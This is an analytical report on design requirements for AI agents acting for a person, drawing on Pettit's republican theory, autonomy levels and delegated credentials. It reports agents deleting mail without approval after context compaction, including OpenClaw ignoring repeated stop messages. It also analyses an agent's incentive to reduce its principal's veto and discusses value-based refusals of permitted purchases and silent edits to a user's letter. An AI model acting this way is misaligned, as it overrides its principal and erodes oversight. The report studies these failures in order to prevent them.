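# Design requirements for AI agents that act on a person's behalf

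## What it means for an AI agent to act for someone

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can take actions as well as produce text. Personal agents read their users' mail, arrange their travel, pay with their cards and write to other people in their names. Economists and lawyers use the term "principal" for the person an agent acts for. The principal saves time but gives the agent a good deal of power. An agent that can pay bills might pay the wrong one, and an agent with access to years of the principal's mail has most of the information anyone would need to influence them.

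Four proposed requirements deal with that power. The agent should not dominate the person, which means that neither it nor the company running it should hold a power to interfere in the person's affairs that the person does not control, even if nobody ever uses it. It should leave the person's judgement intact, so that they still form their own goals and weigh their own reasons, however much of the execution they delegate. It should not manipulate the person, that is, influence them by bypassing or weakening their reasoning. And it should not cause a loss that neither it nor the person can undo unless the task requires it, no smaller loss would do, and the loss does not outweigh what the task is worth to the person.

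Agents with this kind of reach are already consumer products. Google's Gemini assistant has been able to phone businesses and check out with Google Pay for users in the United States since November 2026 (Giret, 2026, *Google Gemini Can Now Call Businesses and Complete Purchases on Users’ Behalf*). The calls work in all but five states, and card payments use Visa and Mastercard tokens in place of the card number (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*). Anthropic's personal agent, Claude Duet, began in October as a research preview with a waitlist for paying subscribers (CBS News, *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know*).

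To make the requirements easier to test, suppose a household agent works for one person and has access to their mail, calendar, payment card and messages. It can read, send, file and delete mail, move appointments, buy things, and text friends and tradespeople from the person's number. The person gives it errands in a sentence or two (clear the inbox, rebook the cancelled flight, renew the home insurance) and has told it to ask before deleting anything. A provider runs the agent and can change its software overnight. The agent's counterparties are the airline, the insurer and the plumber, and some of them use their own agents.

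### How an agent works

The language model inside the household agent takes in text, and often images, and produces text. A surrounding program, usually called the scaffold, does everything else. It sends the model the person's request and a list of available tools. When the model's output names a tool, the scaffold runs that tool, adds the result to the text so far and calls the model again. *Slipstream* (2026), a paper on long-running agents, describes this as a loop of reasoning, acting and observing, with the accumulated text as the agent's working state. To clear an inbox, the agent might make tool calls to list the newest two hundred messages, open a dozen of them, and then delete each one that looks like advertising.

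Credentials, such as a password, an access token or a stored card, determine which of an agent's tool calls succeed, and therefore its scope, the set of actions and resources open to it. An instruction like "ask me before deleting" is a weaker limit because it is only text in the model's input that makes a deletion less likely. If the agent tries to delete an email without asking, the mail server will still carry out the deletion because it checks only the credential.

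That line of text can also disappear. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (He, 2026), a guide published by Anthropic, explains how tool results, the model's reasoning and the user's messages pile up until they reach that limit. Recall gets worse even before then. Developers can give the agent a memory (notes stored outside the window for later use), clear out old tool results, or use compaction, in which a model summarises the whole history and carries on from the summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that most scaffolds trigger compaction when the window is 90 to 95 per cent full. *RECAP* (2026) prints a prompt for a "handoff summary for another agent", covering progress, constraints and next steps. After compaction, the agent no longer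 has any information that the summary left out.

Summaries of an agent's earlier context tend to leave out prohibitions. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest which emails to delete and told it "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. When prompted to continue after compaction, it deleted mail without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction. Repeating the instruction right after compaction reduced the number to 13. The sessions came from 20 random seeds with five follow-up messages each, and the agent ran on a fairly small open-weight model, so the exact rate is less reliable than the direction of the effect. In a wider test, the summarisers kept 17 per cent of such instructions on average. Adding a separate component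 that extracted the instructions and appended them to the summary raised this to over 90 per cent.

Salle and colleagues found a milder version of the loss in real coding sessions. Of 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction, 81 per cent survived it. Only 6 per cent of specifications of what to build were lost, compared with about 36 per cent of instructions about how to work or what to leave alone. Their explanation is that the agent can reread a half-built program on disk, whereas "don't touch the billing code" exists only in the conversation. The same would hold for an agent managing an inbox, which could reread the emails but not a lost instruction about how to handle them. Models differ a great deal. In a separate test with three rules, one model's summaries dropped 2.7 of them on average and another's dropped 0.5. The problem may well shrink as models improve.

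### Delegating compared with using a tool

When someone tells the household agent to "sort out Thursday", the agent makes the changes that the person would make themselves in a calendar app. *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a workshop paper by Mateescu (September 2026), distinguishes assistive systems, which support a decision and leave the action to the person, from agentic ones, which act in the person's name through a chain of steps. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), likewise treats delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility as well as a division of work, which raises the question of who answers for the outcome.

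A person who gives an agent a task also gives it discretion, because nobody specifies a task completely. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) point out in *Babysitting AI Agents* that the agent therefore decides how to interpret the request, which actions to take, and how to report back. For example, "Rebook my flight" leaves open the airline, the price, the connection, whether to take a refund or a voucher, and whether to tell the friend who was going to meet the plane.

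Economists call this trade the principal-agent problem and have studied it for decades. According to *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), delegation saves the principal's attention but becomes risky when the two parties' goals diverge and the agent's behaviour is hard to monitor. The paper also draws on Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever has the information. If the household agent searches four hundred flights and shows the person three, the person has the formal authority but the agent has much of the real authority. A human agent in that position owes the principal a legal duty of loyalty. A software agent may have no rival goals, and Tomašev and colleagues think most present agents arguably have no hidden agenda. But a badly specified objective can pull the agent's choices away from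 the person's interests as effectively as rival goals would.

### Five levels of autonomy

The designer decides how much the person still does. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and sorts agents into five levels by the role left to the user. The last column applies these levels to the household agent and a cancelled flight.

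| Level | The person's role | What the person controls | Rebooking the flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The plan and every decision; the agent helps on request | The person searches; the agent explains the fare rules |
| 2 | Collaborator | A shared plan, which the person can edit, and any step, which they can take over | The agent compares fares while the person deals with the hotel |
| 3 | Consultant | Feedback and preferences, though perhaps no direct way to take over | The agent asks whether price or arrival time matters more, then books |
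| 4 | Approver | A yes or no on consequential actions, and help when the agent gets stuck | The agent picks a flight and asks before paying |
| 5 | Observer | An activity log and an emergency off-switch | The agent books; the person finds out from the log |

At both level 3 and level 4, the agent does the work and occasionally consults the person. A level 3 agent asks what the person wants, while a level 4 agent has already chosen what to do and asks for consent. Feng and colleagues worry that a disengaged approver will consent to anything. They leave open how an agent could reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to ask about.

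Autonomy in this sense is separate from both capability and scope. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every step. An agent that runs unsupervised all day but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and narrow scope, while one with full access to someone's bank account may still ask before each action. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, add that whether an action can be undone depends on the action, regardless of who authorises it. For example, a non-refundable fare is still non-refundable after the person has approved it.

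The household agent works mostly at level 4, and at level 5 for small chores such as filing newsletters. The level alone does not determine whether an agent meets the four requirements. For example, a level 1 assistant that only summarises fare rules can still give a slanted summary, while a level 5 agent that only files newsletters probably doesn't threaten anyone's freedom.

### Why doing the task correctly is not enough

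Developers usually judge agents by how many tasks they complete. Pallikala and Hariprasad (2026), in *EEFA*, imagine an email agent that completes 95 per cent of its tasks but opens private messages unnecessarily, passes sensitive information to third parties, takes irreversible steps without asking and misstates who it is to outside contacts. The completion rate would not reveal any of these failures. Salle and colleagues found a similar problem in an experiment. When they forced earlier and more frequent compaction on two models with large context windows, the models' benchmark scores barely changed, even though the summaries were losing the tasks' rules against cheating.

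Users at least sometimes notice problems that task scores miss. Mittal and colleagues cite research on "delegation regret" in which people often regretted that an agent had overstepped its authority, even when they rated the finished work a success. In their own study of 73 experienced users, the failures that participants considered most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. User complaints are therefore an unreliable way to find the problems that task scores miss.

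In the cancelled flight example, the agent could get the person to the right city at a fair price and still fail any of four different requirements. It might use a card credential that the person can't revoke. It might decide without asking that saving forty pounds matters more than being home for dinner. It might rush the person's approval by inventing a shortage of seats. Or it might buy a non-refundable ticket when the trip is still uncertain and a refundable one costs only a few pounds more.

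### Where the requirements come from, and some rival lists

The four come from separate literatures. Non-domination comes from republican political theory, particularly Philip Pettit's account of freedom. The concern for judgement comes from the philosophy of autonomy, the objection to manipulation from the ethics of influence, and the limit on irreversible costs from the economics and law of irreversible harm. Nobody designed them as a set, so they overlap in places and conflict in others.

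The field also has no agreed list of design principles. *ADEPTS* (2025) lists six for agents, *A Framework of User Experience Principles for Human-AI Agent Interaction* (2026) lists eight for the workplace, and *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists 14. Three other lists deal more directly with power, and each divides the subject differently.

The oldest of these papers, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, is a 2023 white paper from OpenAI by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, written when agents could do little in the real world. It proposes seven practices: checking that the agent suits the task, restricting its actions and requiring approval for some, giving it cautious defaults, making its activity legible, monitoring it automatically, making its actions traceable to someone, and keeping it interruptible. It divides the work among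 the model's developer, the company that deploys the agent, and the user. The practices are nearly all things to build or do, and the paper says much less about what is owed to the person the agent acts for. It also says that the practices are insufficient on their own.

Mateescu starts instead with five conditions for legitimate delegation. The person must have authorised it and be able to withdraw the authority; its scope must be limited; the person must be able to reconstruct what the agent did and why; they must be able to interrupt, contest or revise it; and repeated delegation must not weaken their practical capacity to supervise and judge. A perfectly reliable system could fail all five. The last condition is close to the requirement about judgement, and the first four relate to domination. No condition specifically covers manipulation or weighing a permanent loss against the worth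 of the errand. Mateescu does not present the list as exhaustive.

EEFA, the framework that Pallikala and Hariprasad published in November 2026, scores an agent's ethical conduct on five weighted dimensions, which are autonomy preservation (25 per cent), harm avoidance (25 per cent), transparency and non-deception (20 per cent), privacy (15 per cent) and accountability (15 per cent). Raters give each sub-criterion 0, 1 or 2 based on what the agent did, disregarding its stated intentions. A dimension with *m* sub-criteria scores 10 × (sum of ratings) ÷ (2*m*), and the overall score is the weighted sum of the five.

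The framework's coverage is good, and it names both irreversibility and proportionality, but the way it combines scores is a problem. Irreversibility is one of four sub-criteria under harm avoidance, so an agent that ignores it and does everything else perfectly loses 2.5 points on that dimension and about 0.6 overall. That agent could permanently delete ten years of photographs and still score 9.4 out of 10. The framework does ask raters to report their evidence beside the score, and the paper acknowledges that the weights are a design choice and that the framework has not yet been tested. But a requirement, as this report uses the term, is a condition that must hold, and high scores elsewhere can't make up for failing it.

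### Requirements and mechanisms

A requirement states what must hold between the agent and the person. A mechanism is whatever makes it hold, such as an approval prompt, a spending limit, a log or an off-switch. Shavit and colleagues illustrate the difference with a user who does not live in Japan and asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have blocked purchases without approval, the user could have withheld their card, and the airline could have required a human's consent. Any of these mechanisms might have prevented the disproportionate and irreversible cost.

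A requirement is easy to confuse with the mechanism meant to meet it, partly because people ask for mechanisms. In the survey behind *A Framework of User Experience Principles for Human-AI Agent Interaction*, 95 per cent of participants wanted a human to confirm every critical business decision before an agent acts on it. A company can add that confirmation step and still have no meaningful human review if its staff click through without reading.

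In the inbox experiment, the user's safeguard was a sentence in the conversation. It worked until a summary left it out, and the agent's credential still allowed it to delete mail. If the credential had allowed only reading and filing, the agent could not have deleted anything, even without that sentence.

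## Non-domination: power that the person does not control

Suppose that for a year the household agent has deleted only what the person told it to delete and paid only the bills they wanted to pay. Its credential would still let it empty the mailbox, and its provider could change its behaviour overnight. On the republican theory of freedom, the person already has grounds for complaint, because they can run their own affairs only as long as someone else remains well disposed.

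"Republican" here refers to ancient Rome, not to political parties. The Romans called a slave's dependence on a master *dominatio* and contrasted it with the position of a free person, who could act without anyone's permission. The philosopher Philip Pettit has been developing a modern version of the theory since the 1990s.

### What domination means

In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit argued that one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. This holds even if the dominating party never uses that capacity, as *Review of Philip Pettit's Republicanism* (2018) explains. Hamilton's *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes a slightly earlier definition by Pettit, in which the dominating party can interfere "with impunity and at will".

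Pettit used "arbitrary" to describe interference that nobody checks, but some readers thought the definition covered only wrongful interference. By *On the People's Terms* (2012), he had replaced the word with "uncontrolled", as Simpson points out in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017). A person controls someone else's power over them if the other can use it only on terms that the person imposes. Lovett and Pettit's *Preserving Republican Freedom* (2019) gives a definition in which freedom is a matter of degree. A person is free in a choice to the extent that no one else has an uncontrolled ability to interfere in it voluntarily.

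In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that one party can interfere with another by removing an option, replacing it with a different one (usually by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. The household agent could remove an option by declining an invitation before the person sees it, or misrepresent one by falsely telling them that the cheap flight has sold out.

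The standard example is a slave whose kindly master never interferes. The slave does as he likes, but only while the master stays kind. Lovett and Pettit say the same of nineteenth-century wives whose husbands had legal power over them but chose not to use it. Pettit's modern example is an employer who could fire an employee for speaking out about the government but lets everyone speak freely at election time. Pettit says the employee has latitude but not liberty.

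The theory doesn't condemn every imbalance of power. Pettit is mainly concerned with basic liberties, such as managing one's own affairs, communicating with others and making contracts. A household agent with access to mail, money and contracts clearly affects these liberties. Their protection doesn't have to be total, but it must be enough that people can look each other in the eye without the other's power to interfere giving them reason for fear or deference.

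### How it differs from interference, coercion and bad outcomes

People can interfere without dominating. Simpson retells Pettit's example of a drinker who gives a friend the key to the alcohol cabinet and has the friend promise to return it only after 24 hours' notice. If the friend refuses to hand it over at once, the friend is interfering, but on the drinker's own terms. Refusing out of spite, or even for the drinker's own good, would be domination.

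Coercion is interference by force or threats. Pettit (2012) argues in *On the People's Terms* that a state can coerce its citizens without dominating them if they share equally in controlling it. Loss of control is broader than domination, since a storm can take control away from someone without giving it to anyone else. People can also do very well while dominated, or badly while free. The table applies these distinctions to the household agent.

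| What happens | Is it interference? | Does anyone dominate the person? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent could delete all the mail and nobody could stop it, but it never does | No | Yes |
| The agent blocks late-night purchases under a rule that the person set and can lift with a day's notice | Yes | No |
| A power cut stops the agent from renewing the insurance | No | No |
| The provider threatens to lock the account unless the person hands over more data | Yes, by threat | Yes, if the person has no recourse |
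| The agent misreads a date and books the wrong flight | No, because it is a mistake | Only if the agent or provider also has unchecked power |

*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) defines domination differently. It models a person's freedom as the set of lives open to them, which they rank by their own values. A party dominates a person when it has enough power over the person's information or circumstances to make them choose whatever it wants, whether or not the choice fits their values. Coercion, exploitation and unjustified paternalism are all forms of domination in this sense, and assistance is its opposite.

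The two definitions differ on an agent that has unchecked power and always uses it to advance the person's own goals. London and Heidari would count that agent as assisting, while for Pettit it is the kindly master. Pettit's definition is easier to build into a design, because a designer can find out who holds an access token or can push an update, but can't easily observe whose goals an agent is serving. The separate requirement about manipulation also largely covers steering people towards someone else's goals.

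### The argument for the requirement

The case for non-domination in personal agents has three premises.

1. A person is unfree if someone else can interfere with their choices at will and unchecked.
2. An agent with standing access to a person's affairs has that power, or else the provider that can change it by an update does.
3. Good behaviour does not remove the power.

So even a well-behaved agent leaves the person unfree unless it is answerable to them. Hamilton quotes three remedies from Pettit that suggest what this could involve: protecting the weaker party, regulating how the stronger party uses its resources, and giving the weaker party new resources. For the household agent, these might be a narrower credential, a law on what providers may change without consent, and a way for the person to inspect the agent's actions and withdraw its access.

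### Does unused power make anyone unfree?

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two defenders of freedom as non-interference, reject the first premise. In their view, someone else's power reduces a person's freedom only to the extent that it makes interference probable. An agent that will almost certainly never interfere therefore barely reduces the person's freedom. This view ought to appeal to developers, who can measure a failure rate and try to lower it.

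Lovett and Pettit answer that republicans do care about probability. Republicans want a person to be protected whatever the powerful party is inclined to do, and they want that protection to be as reliable as possible in each case. Pettit adds that someone under another's power has two separate worries, the chance of interference and the power itself, and that the second worry remains however small that chance becomes.

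This clarifies the republican position more than it defends it, since it gives no new reason to object to a reliably kind master. For personal agents, though, the republican view and the view that such a master is acceptable often lead to the same advice. Nobody can reliably estimate the chance that a provider will change its owner, prices or policies within five years, and a low failure rate for this month's model is weak evidence about next month's.

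Unused power can also change what people do. Hamilton describes a man shopping for an engagement ring who uses a private browser window so that targeted advertisements won't spoil the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, but he has adapted to a system he can't control. Someone might likewise leave a sentence out of an email because their agent will read it. Carter and Kramer could reply that such people are responding to probable interference, so these examples don't settle the dispute.

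Simpson accepts Pettit's reasoning for the sake of argument and tries to show that it makes freedom impossible. He imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could together overpower him, though none could alone. All three are kind, but the slave still depends on their goodwill, so by Pettit's standard they dominate him. By the same standard, neighbours dominate one another, because almost any group of them could overpower almost anyone. A state strong enough to prevent this would itself be a danger unless the people could unite to resist it, and then they could also unite against any individual. Niko Kolodny makes a related objection.

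Pettit replies by distinguishing what an existing agent can do from the possibility that a dangerous agent will come into being. In his view, only an existing agent dominates, and only if it knows that it has the power. Hostile customers in a café dominate a newcomer when each knows that the others would back them up. The difference is small, since Simpson's three masters could discover their joint power in a minute's conversation. But the objection matters little for personal agents, because a provider is an existing, organised company that knows what its update system can do and needs no coalition.

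Kolodny's own theory may be a bigger threat to the premise. He thinks people mainly object to subordination, which means ranking below another human being. He says it would be "a kind of category mistake" to say that someone ranks below a company, and presumably the same goes for software. Pettit answers that people under a master complain chiefly of being vulnerable to his power, and only secondarily of their lower rank. The household agent example seems to support Pettit, because someone can reasonably object to a company having unchecked power over their mailbox without feeling outranked by anybody.

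### Is it the agent or the provider that has the power?

Hamilton reports an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms can't dominate anyone because they have no will or intentions. Sparks and Jayaram suggest that automated government could reduce domination by leaving officials less discretion, but they accept that an algorithm might transmit the will of its creators. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) similarly argue in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that if an AI's built-in values coerce its users, the coercer is whoever chose those values, and the AI is only the means.

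Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, a dissertation at Delft University of Technology, develops this view most fully. Maas divides people into the "shapers" of an AI system, who develop and deploy it, and the "affected", who include its users and wider society. Maas gives three reasons why shapers dominate the affected. Shapers make decisions that others have to live with, the systems are too opaque for anyone to assign responsibility reliably, and legal and economic structures make it hard for the affected to contest what happens.

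Maas writes about systems in sectors such as healthcare and public administration, where people rarely choose the software, whereas the household agent's principal chose the agent and gives it instructions every day. The first reason still applies fully, because the provider decides which model runs and what it will refuse to do. The second applies partly, because the person may never learn why the agent chose one flight over another. How far the third applies depends on the country's laws and the number of competing agents.

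A provider does not give up any power by explaining itself better. Maas (2024), in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, compares such a provider to a dictator who tells his subjects exactly when and why he will interfere. His subjects understand him better, but nothing forces him to serve their interests. Maas therefore thinks that system design alone cannot secure non-domination, and that people need "participation teeth", meaning legal rights that force developers to take their input into account.

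The objection that software has no will therefore mostly shifts the charge of domination from the agent to the provider, which the second premise allows. The charge may still apply to the agent too. Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably bring about a goal across varying circumstances, guided by its representations of them. A household agent that can rebook a flight despite strikes, sold-out connections and a changed budget plausibly meets this definition. It is less clear whether the agent also knows its own power, as Pettit requires of a dominator, though its input includes a list of its tools and it can usually describe what they would do.

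This question becomes practical when someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, where no provider can update it. The view that only providers can dominate seems wrong here, or at least incomplete, because it implies that the agent could not dominate that person even if it had every password and no limits. Pettit discusses lifeguards hired by a local council, who act on a small set of ready-made plans. They would dominate swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. An agent with unlimited access looks similar, regardless of who installed it.

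### Can good training be a check?

If training reliably prevents an agent from interfering, it might itself be a check on the agent's power. Pettit generally holds that goodwill and moral conviction aren't enough, because someone who has them can still change their mind. Simpson notes that an internal check can be an exception if it is disabling, like a phobia, so that someone can't bring themselves to interfere at all.

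Current training falls short of that. The inbox agent that Wang and colleagues tested obeyed its instruction until a summary left the instruction out, and then it sometimes deleted mail. Future training may be much more dependable, and an agent that was unable to send money without permission would no longer have that power over the person. But the provider trains the agent and can usually retrain it, so a trained limit may remove the agent's power while leaving the provider's intact. Lovett and Pettit report that republicans disagree about whether the person must control the power themselves. Some would accept control by allies or by well-designed laws, so training that an independent body could inspect and enforce might satisfy them.

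Lang (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, relies on design in a similar way. He proposes an advisor that takes in information only from its user, which should keep out the influence of third parties if companies honour the design. He treats how to make them honour it as a separate question, but it is central to non-domination, because a company that could drop the design whenever it liked would have power over users that they do not control, even while it honoured the design. Lang agrees with his critic, Matthieu Queloz, that preventing domination should come before making the advice as good as possible.

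A well-behaved agent might also have a reason to weaken the person's control. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) writes an agent's expected success as *X*\* − *vL*, where *X*\* is its expected success if nobody overrides it, *v* is the probability of an override, and *L* is the expected loss when one happens. With *X*\* at 100 and *L* at 50, halving *v* from 0.2 to 0.1 raises expected success from 90 to 95, even if the agent's goal is entirely benign.

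Whether it pays to do anything about the veto depends on the costs. Clark gives the net gain from a tactic as

*R* = *q*Δ − *c* − *p*(*d*′ − *d*),

where *q* is the chance that the tactic works, Δ is what the agent then recovers, *c* is the cost of trying, *p* is the chance of provoking an override that would not otherwise have happened, *d*′ is the expected loss from that override, and *d* is the original expected loss, *vL*. To take invented numbers, let *q* be 0.5, Δ 5, *c* 1, *d*′ 50 and *d* 10. If the person has a 5 per cent chance of noticing and stepping in, the tactic loses 0.5. If the chance is 1 per cent, it gains 1.1. In this example, better visibility is enough to remove the incentive.

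People can become less likely to override an agent for good or bad reasons. Clark calls this trust when they can still see what the agent does and could still stop it, but decide they don't need to. It is capture when the agent has degraded their information or options so that they no longer object. The person approves everything in both cases, so a year without overrides is poor evidence of which one has happened.

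Clark's argument covers only agents that treat overrides as pure loss. An agent that expects the person to catch its mistakes has reason to want the veto kept, and nobody knows how many real systems fit either description. Part of the argument is also weaker for personal agents. Clark says an agent serving all of humanity would lose little by manipulating a few overseers, because their lost autonomy is a tiny share of everyone's welfare. He writes that loss as *μρX*\*, where *μ* is the weight the goal gives to autonomy and *ρ* is the share of the population holding the veto. If the household's principal is both the only overseer and the only person whose welfare the goal covers, *ρ* is 1 and the deterrent to manipulation is strongest. There is no such deterrent if *μ* is zero, as it might be for an agent trained only to complete tasks or collect good ratings.

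*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) raises a longer-term problem. People can control powerful institutions because they can monitor, contest and override them, and Pettit's theory assumes that people and institutions are roughly comparable in ability. It is unclear what contesting a decision would mean if the agent were far better than the person at the relevant reasoning. The person can cancel a payment card without matching the agent's reasoning, which is one advantage of checks that remove an option over checks that require an argument. However, a sufficiently persuasive agent might still talk the person out of cancelling the card.

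### Is the freedom to uninstall enough?

Being able to delete the household agent does not fully answer the worry about the kindly master, although a slave had no such way out. Hamilton gives two replies to the same defence of social media. Avoiding the systems can be extremely difficult once they are part of ordinary email and work, and people who leave are still subject to the systems' effects on politics and on everyone else.

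Only the difficulty of leaving is straightforward to apply to a personal agent. Leaving is probably easy in the first week and much harder after three years, when the agent has learned the person's preferences and handled all their renewals. Steingrüber and Baum similarly argue that an AI that won't do something is no more coercive than a supermarket that sells only vegan food, provided the user can easily go elsewhere. That argument would fail if one assistant became the standard way to shop.

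Being able to leave easily protects a person only partly from domination. People usually leave after the agent has interfered, and uninstalling it can't recall a letter it has already sent, so the protection is weakest for actions that nobody can reverse. Uninstalling also might not cancel the access token or remove the data that the provider holds. If every alternative gives its provider the same unchecked power, switching only changes who holds that power. Freedom to leave reduces domination when leaving is easy, cuts off access immediately and gives the person a better alternative, and designers can do something about the first two conditions.

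### Three cases

**A silent update.** The provider replaces the model overnight, and the agent starts archiving messages that it used to leave in the inbox. The person notices a month later, after missing a school deadline. The domination began before the update, because the provider could already change the agent without any check from the person. A security patch that leaves the person's options alone is not interference, but a new filing rule that hides messages from them plausibly is, at least if the provider knew it would hide them. If the person had agreed to updates on terms they could enforce, such as advance notice and a right to refuse, the case would be more like the friend with the key.

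**A refusal based on the provider's values.** Steingrüber and Baum imagine an assistant that won't buy meat, and another that won't gender an email draft as its user asks. Neither user accepts the values behind the refusal. But if the assistant openly refuses to buy meat and the person can easily buy it from a butcher, the refusal doesn't take away much of their choice. It is annoying but usually not domination. It would be different if shops accepted orders only through such agents, or if the agent interfered by misrepresentation, such as by falsely saying that the butcher had sold out.

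Some researchers would let the people affected decide an AI's values through votes or deliberation. Steingrüber and Baum doubt that this can fully justify the chosen values, because the voting rules also need a justification, and what everyone agrees on may be too little to guide an agent. Republican theorists ask for a little less than agreement, namely that each person has an equal share of control. Someone who lost a fair vote about meat would have had that share, even though they would still face a refusal they disliked.

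A person writes an angry letter to their landlord and asks the agent to send it. The agent softens two paragraphs first, gets a good result, and never mentions the change. On Pettit's account, two versions of an action count as the same option if the differences don't matter to the person, or by convention, as when someone doesn't care whether their complaint goes by post or email. Fixing a spelling mistake therefore keeps the option the same, but removing a threat to withhold rent replaces it without the person's knowledge, even if they would have been grateful for the change.

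London and Heidari would probably object to the softened letter too. They allow paternalism only when, among other conditions, there is no way to tell the person what they need to know to choose for themselves, and in this case the agent could have asked. An agent that could rewrite every letter unchecked but never does is objectionable only under Pettit's definition.

### The person's power over the agent

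The remedy for the agent's unchecked power is to give the person a veto. A strong veto lets them stop the agent at any time for any reason. Clark observes that this is itself a textbook case of arbitrary power over the agent. If the agent were the kind of being that non-domination protects, the arrangement would be wrong under the first premise. Clark does not resolve this symmetry.

Pettit's theory avoids the problem by following Kolodny in assuming that domination matters only when it affects natural persons. A company or a machine can therefore dominate, but it can't be wronged by being dominated. Pettit's paper is not about AI, and he doesn't defend the assumption for that case. Someone who thinks that software agents have no interests of their own can accept it without further argument, but anyone who thinks they might have interests would need another reason why the person may hold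 a power over the agent that the agent may not hold over the person.

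## Keeping the agent's power under the person's control

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, posted screenshots of an AI agent clearing out her email while she told it to stop. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own computers and instruct through a messaging app. She had asked it to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

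According to the transcription by Willison (2026), Yue asked the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent continued running commands to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on its keep list. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it and killed the processes.

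The screenshots support that sequence of messages and commands, but the explanation comes from Yue's own account. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had used the same workflow on a small test inbox for weeks. She believes that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that the summary lost her instruction. She had also deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and hadn't worked out whether she had missed one. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* doesn't independently confirm her account, since its text is an AI-generated summary of news reports. Still, her explanation is plausible, because it matches the failure in Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment. It is unclear how much of the mail she got back, but some of it was probably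 recoverable, because the commands in the screenshots moved it to the trash.

Afterwards the agent apologised and wrote a rule into its memory file that it must get approval before acting. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* points out that text in that file survives compaction. The rule therefore won't be lost that way, but it is only text, and the agent could still fail to follow it.

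### Does it work without the model's cooperation?

Yue tried three controls. The instruction and the stop messages both failed, and both seem to have depended on the model to read and obey them. Killing the processes worked because the operating system carried that out.

One test of any control over an agent is whether it still works when the model does not behave as intended. This might happen because the model has lost or misinterpreted an instruction, because its provider has retrained it, or because it treats text planted in an email as a command (an attack called prompt injection). A control that passes this test works in all these cases, so nobody has to predict which one will occur.

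*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) turns the same idea into a design requirement. Hard limits on what an agent may perceive and do must sit at "non-learned enforcement points", meaning ordinary software that training can't alter. Ferreira sums this up by saying that the agency module "must not be its own kill-switch". The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments, so it doesn't measure how well the requirement works.

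Non-domination requires more than passing the test. A provider could enforce a spending limit perfectly and still be the only party able to change it. The person must also set the control, or at least be able to enforce the terms on which others set it.

### Credentials narrower than a password

The easiest way to give an agent access to an account is to hand over the password. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls the result impersonation, because the service can't distinguish the agent's actions from the person's. The alternative is delegated authority, in which the agent gets its own token that names both the agent and the person and allows only certain actions.

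Most people have already delegated access in a similar way, by letting a calendar app read their flight bookings. The usual standard for this is OAuth 2.0, which lets one service use an account at another without seeing the password. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) extends OAuth 2.0 to agents in four steps.

1. The person logs in with an identity provider, which issues a token vouching for who they are.
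2. They register the agent, which gets a token describing it.
3. They sign a third token, the delegation token. It refers to the other two, can state what the agent may do, and carries an expiry time or an address where services can check whether the person has revoked it.
4. The airline or mail service checks these tokens before it does what the agent asks.

The delegation token can limit resources (which accounts, files and tools the agent may use) or tasks (which jobs it may do). South and colleagues recommend starting with resources, because a server can check them mechanically. A language model could translate "let it see my travel bookings but not my bank statements" into formal rules, which the person would then review. South and colleagues leave open how reliable that translation would be. Once in place, the rules constrain the agent even if somebody has tricked the model or its goals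 have gone wrong.

Expiry limits the damage a forgotten credential can do. *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks* (2026) sets two time limits on each grant. The first falls from one day for highly trusted agents to six hours for the least trusted, and the second falls from two hours to five minutes. But expiry is inconvenient, and OpenClaw's *Gmail OAuth Setup*, which recommends a credential that can read, send and delete mail, includes a tip for keeping tokens from expiring after seven days.

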